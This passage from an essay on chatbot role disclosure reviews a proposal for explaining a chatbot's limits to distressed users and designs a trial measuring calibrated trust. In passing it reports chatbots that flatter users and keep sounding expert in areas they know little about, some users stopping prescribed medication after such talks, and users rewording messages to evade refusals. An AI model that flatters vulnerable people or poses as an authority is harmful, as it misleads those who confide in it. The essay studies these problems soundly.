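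Others understand and remember the statement but don't change what they do. Wan and Lighthall's review of earlier research reports that disclosures about payday loans, investment funds and credit card fees mostly had little or no effect on behaviour. One famous apparent exception was a scheme that made restaurants display hygiene grades. It seemed to have sharply reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning, but the effect disappeared when other researchers compared the area with neighbouring counties.

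A diner can go to another restaurant, but many people who confide in chatbots have told interviewers that they had nobody else to talk to, even though they knew the chatbots flattered them and offered weak privacy. For them, the useful part of a disclosure may be the alternative it points to.

### A proposal for role induction in chatbots

*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving chatbots their own version of role induction. It starts from the slow role drift that Vecchione and colleagues also found, in which people who came for help with a spreadsheet or a screenplay later ask about their marriage or medication. The chatbot still sounds like an expert, even though the users now know far more about the subject than it does. Some users have stopped taking prescribed drugs after such conversations.

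Under the proposal, the chatbot would watch for the point at which someone starts to raise mental health or broad philosophical questions (the latter because some delusions have grown out of them). It would then do several things in turn:

1. It would describe the role it can play as a supporter, including what data it was trained on and how it produces its replies.
2. It would state where it can't offer support.
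3. It would ask what kind of support the user wants.
4. It would store the answer in its standing instructions and refer back to it later in the conversation.

As a reply to Petra's fourth message, this would come close to the role disclosure she needed, followed by a question. The explanation of training data seems the least necessary part, because a person who has just written that she feels hopeless most days has little use for learning how language models work.

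The usual alternative to explaining a chatbot's limits beforehand is to let users run into them. In the interview studies that Pendse and colleagues draw on, participants felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot suddenly refused to go on, and some then rewrote their messages to get around the refusal. Explaining the limits first might make a later refusal less hurtful and give people less reason to evade it.

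Pendse and colleagues cite research showing that distress makes it harder to take in new information and easier to accept advice from an apparent authority. The second effect is a good reason to explain the chatbot's role, but the first is a reason to doubt that a distressed person will take in the explanation. Therapists deal with this by explaining their role at the first appointment and returning to it later. A chatbot could do the same by keeping the first statement to a sentence and adding to it once the person is calmer.

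Many people use chatbots to avoid forms and waiting, and Pendse and colleagues accept that any extra step could discourage them. Storing the user's preference may not work for long, because one model became much less likely to follow some instructions about its role as a conversation went on.

Pendse and colleagues describe the design but don't test it. They suggest evaluating it with two questionnaires, one on how able people feel to pursue their goals and the other on whether they find the support acceptable. Both are worth having, but neither would show whether people rely on the chatbot more wisely. They also warn that extra information can make a system look more authoritative and its users less careful, and they cite a review which found that fewer than 1% of papers on making AI understandable had tested whether people understood it.

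### The missing trial

A trial could settle a good deal of this by changing one sentence. Adults with everyday worries would talk to a chatbot about a practical problem at work, then about something that had been getting them down. At that point the chatbot would add one of four statements of similar length:

| Group | Statement added when the conversation turns personal |
|---|---|
| Control | "Thank you for telling me. Take whatever time you need, and carry on when you're ready." |
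| Identity disclosure | "Just a reminder that you're talking to an AI. There is no human being writing these replies." |
| Disclaimer | "I'm not a licensed therapist, and nothing I write here is medical or psychological advice." |
| Role disclosure | "I can listen and help you put this into words, but I can't diagnose anything or check on you tomorrow." |

The control group needs a sentence too, so that the effect of the content can be separated from the effect of an interruption. After a few more messages, everyone would return to practical matters and get the chatbot's answers to two factual questions, for example about notice periods and sick pay. One answer, chosen at random, would be wrong. Participants would answer each question before and after seeing the chatbot's answer, and earn money for correct final answers, so following wrong advice would reduce their earnings.

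The main outcome would be calibrated trust, the share of correct advice people follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. On routine matters, the health workers in Rajasthan followed about 85% of the neutral chatbot's correct advice and about 55% of its wrong advice. If the control group followed 85% and 55%, its calibrated trust would be 0.30. A statement could count as worth having if it cut the share of wrong advice followed to 45% without changing the share of correct advice followed, which would raise calibrated trust to 0.40.

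Each participant scores 1 for following only the correct advice, −1 for following only the wrong advice, and 0 otherwise. If the two decisions are independent, the variance of that score is the sum of the variances of the two decisions:

0.85 × 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.375

It comes to the same figure when the second rate is 45%. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = (2.394 + 0.842)² × (0.375 + 0.375) / 0.10² ≈ 786

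The 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The 2.394 replaces the usual 1.96 because the trial compares three statements with the control, and each comparison must meet a stricter standard to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Four groups of 786 make 3,144 people, so the researchers would have to recruit about 3,700 if 15% drop out. People who tend to follow everything or nothing would make the scores less variable, so the trial may need somewhat fewer people.

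This sample is many times the size of those in the Rajasthan and disclaimer-placement studies, but it isn't unusual for an online experiment. Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many people.

Some questions would need a different design. Habituation can't develop in one sitting, so a smaller group should use the chatbot for several weeks and see its statement repeatedly. To find out whether reminders hurt lonely people, researchers would have to measure loneliness beforehand and distress immediately afterwards and the next day. Detecting a difference in the effect on lonely and less lonely participants takes roughly four times the sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size. Researchers could also ask participants a week later whether they had talked to anyone about what was getting them down.

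The researchers would have to screen out people in crisis, who are the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most. They would also need someone on hand for participants who became distressed, and would have to correct the wrong answer before anyone left. With 786 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on a difference in calibrated trust is about six percentage points. Finding no difference would therefore rule out a large benefit but not a gain of five points, which could still matter in a product that millions of people use.
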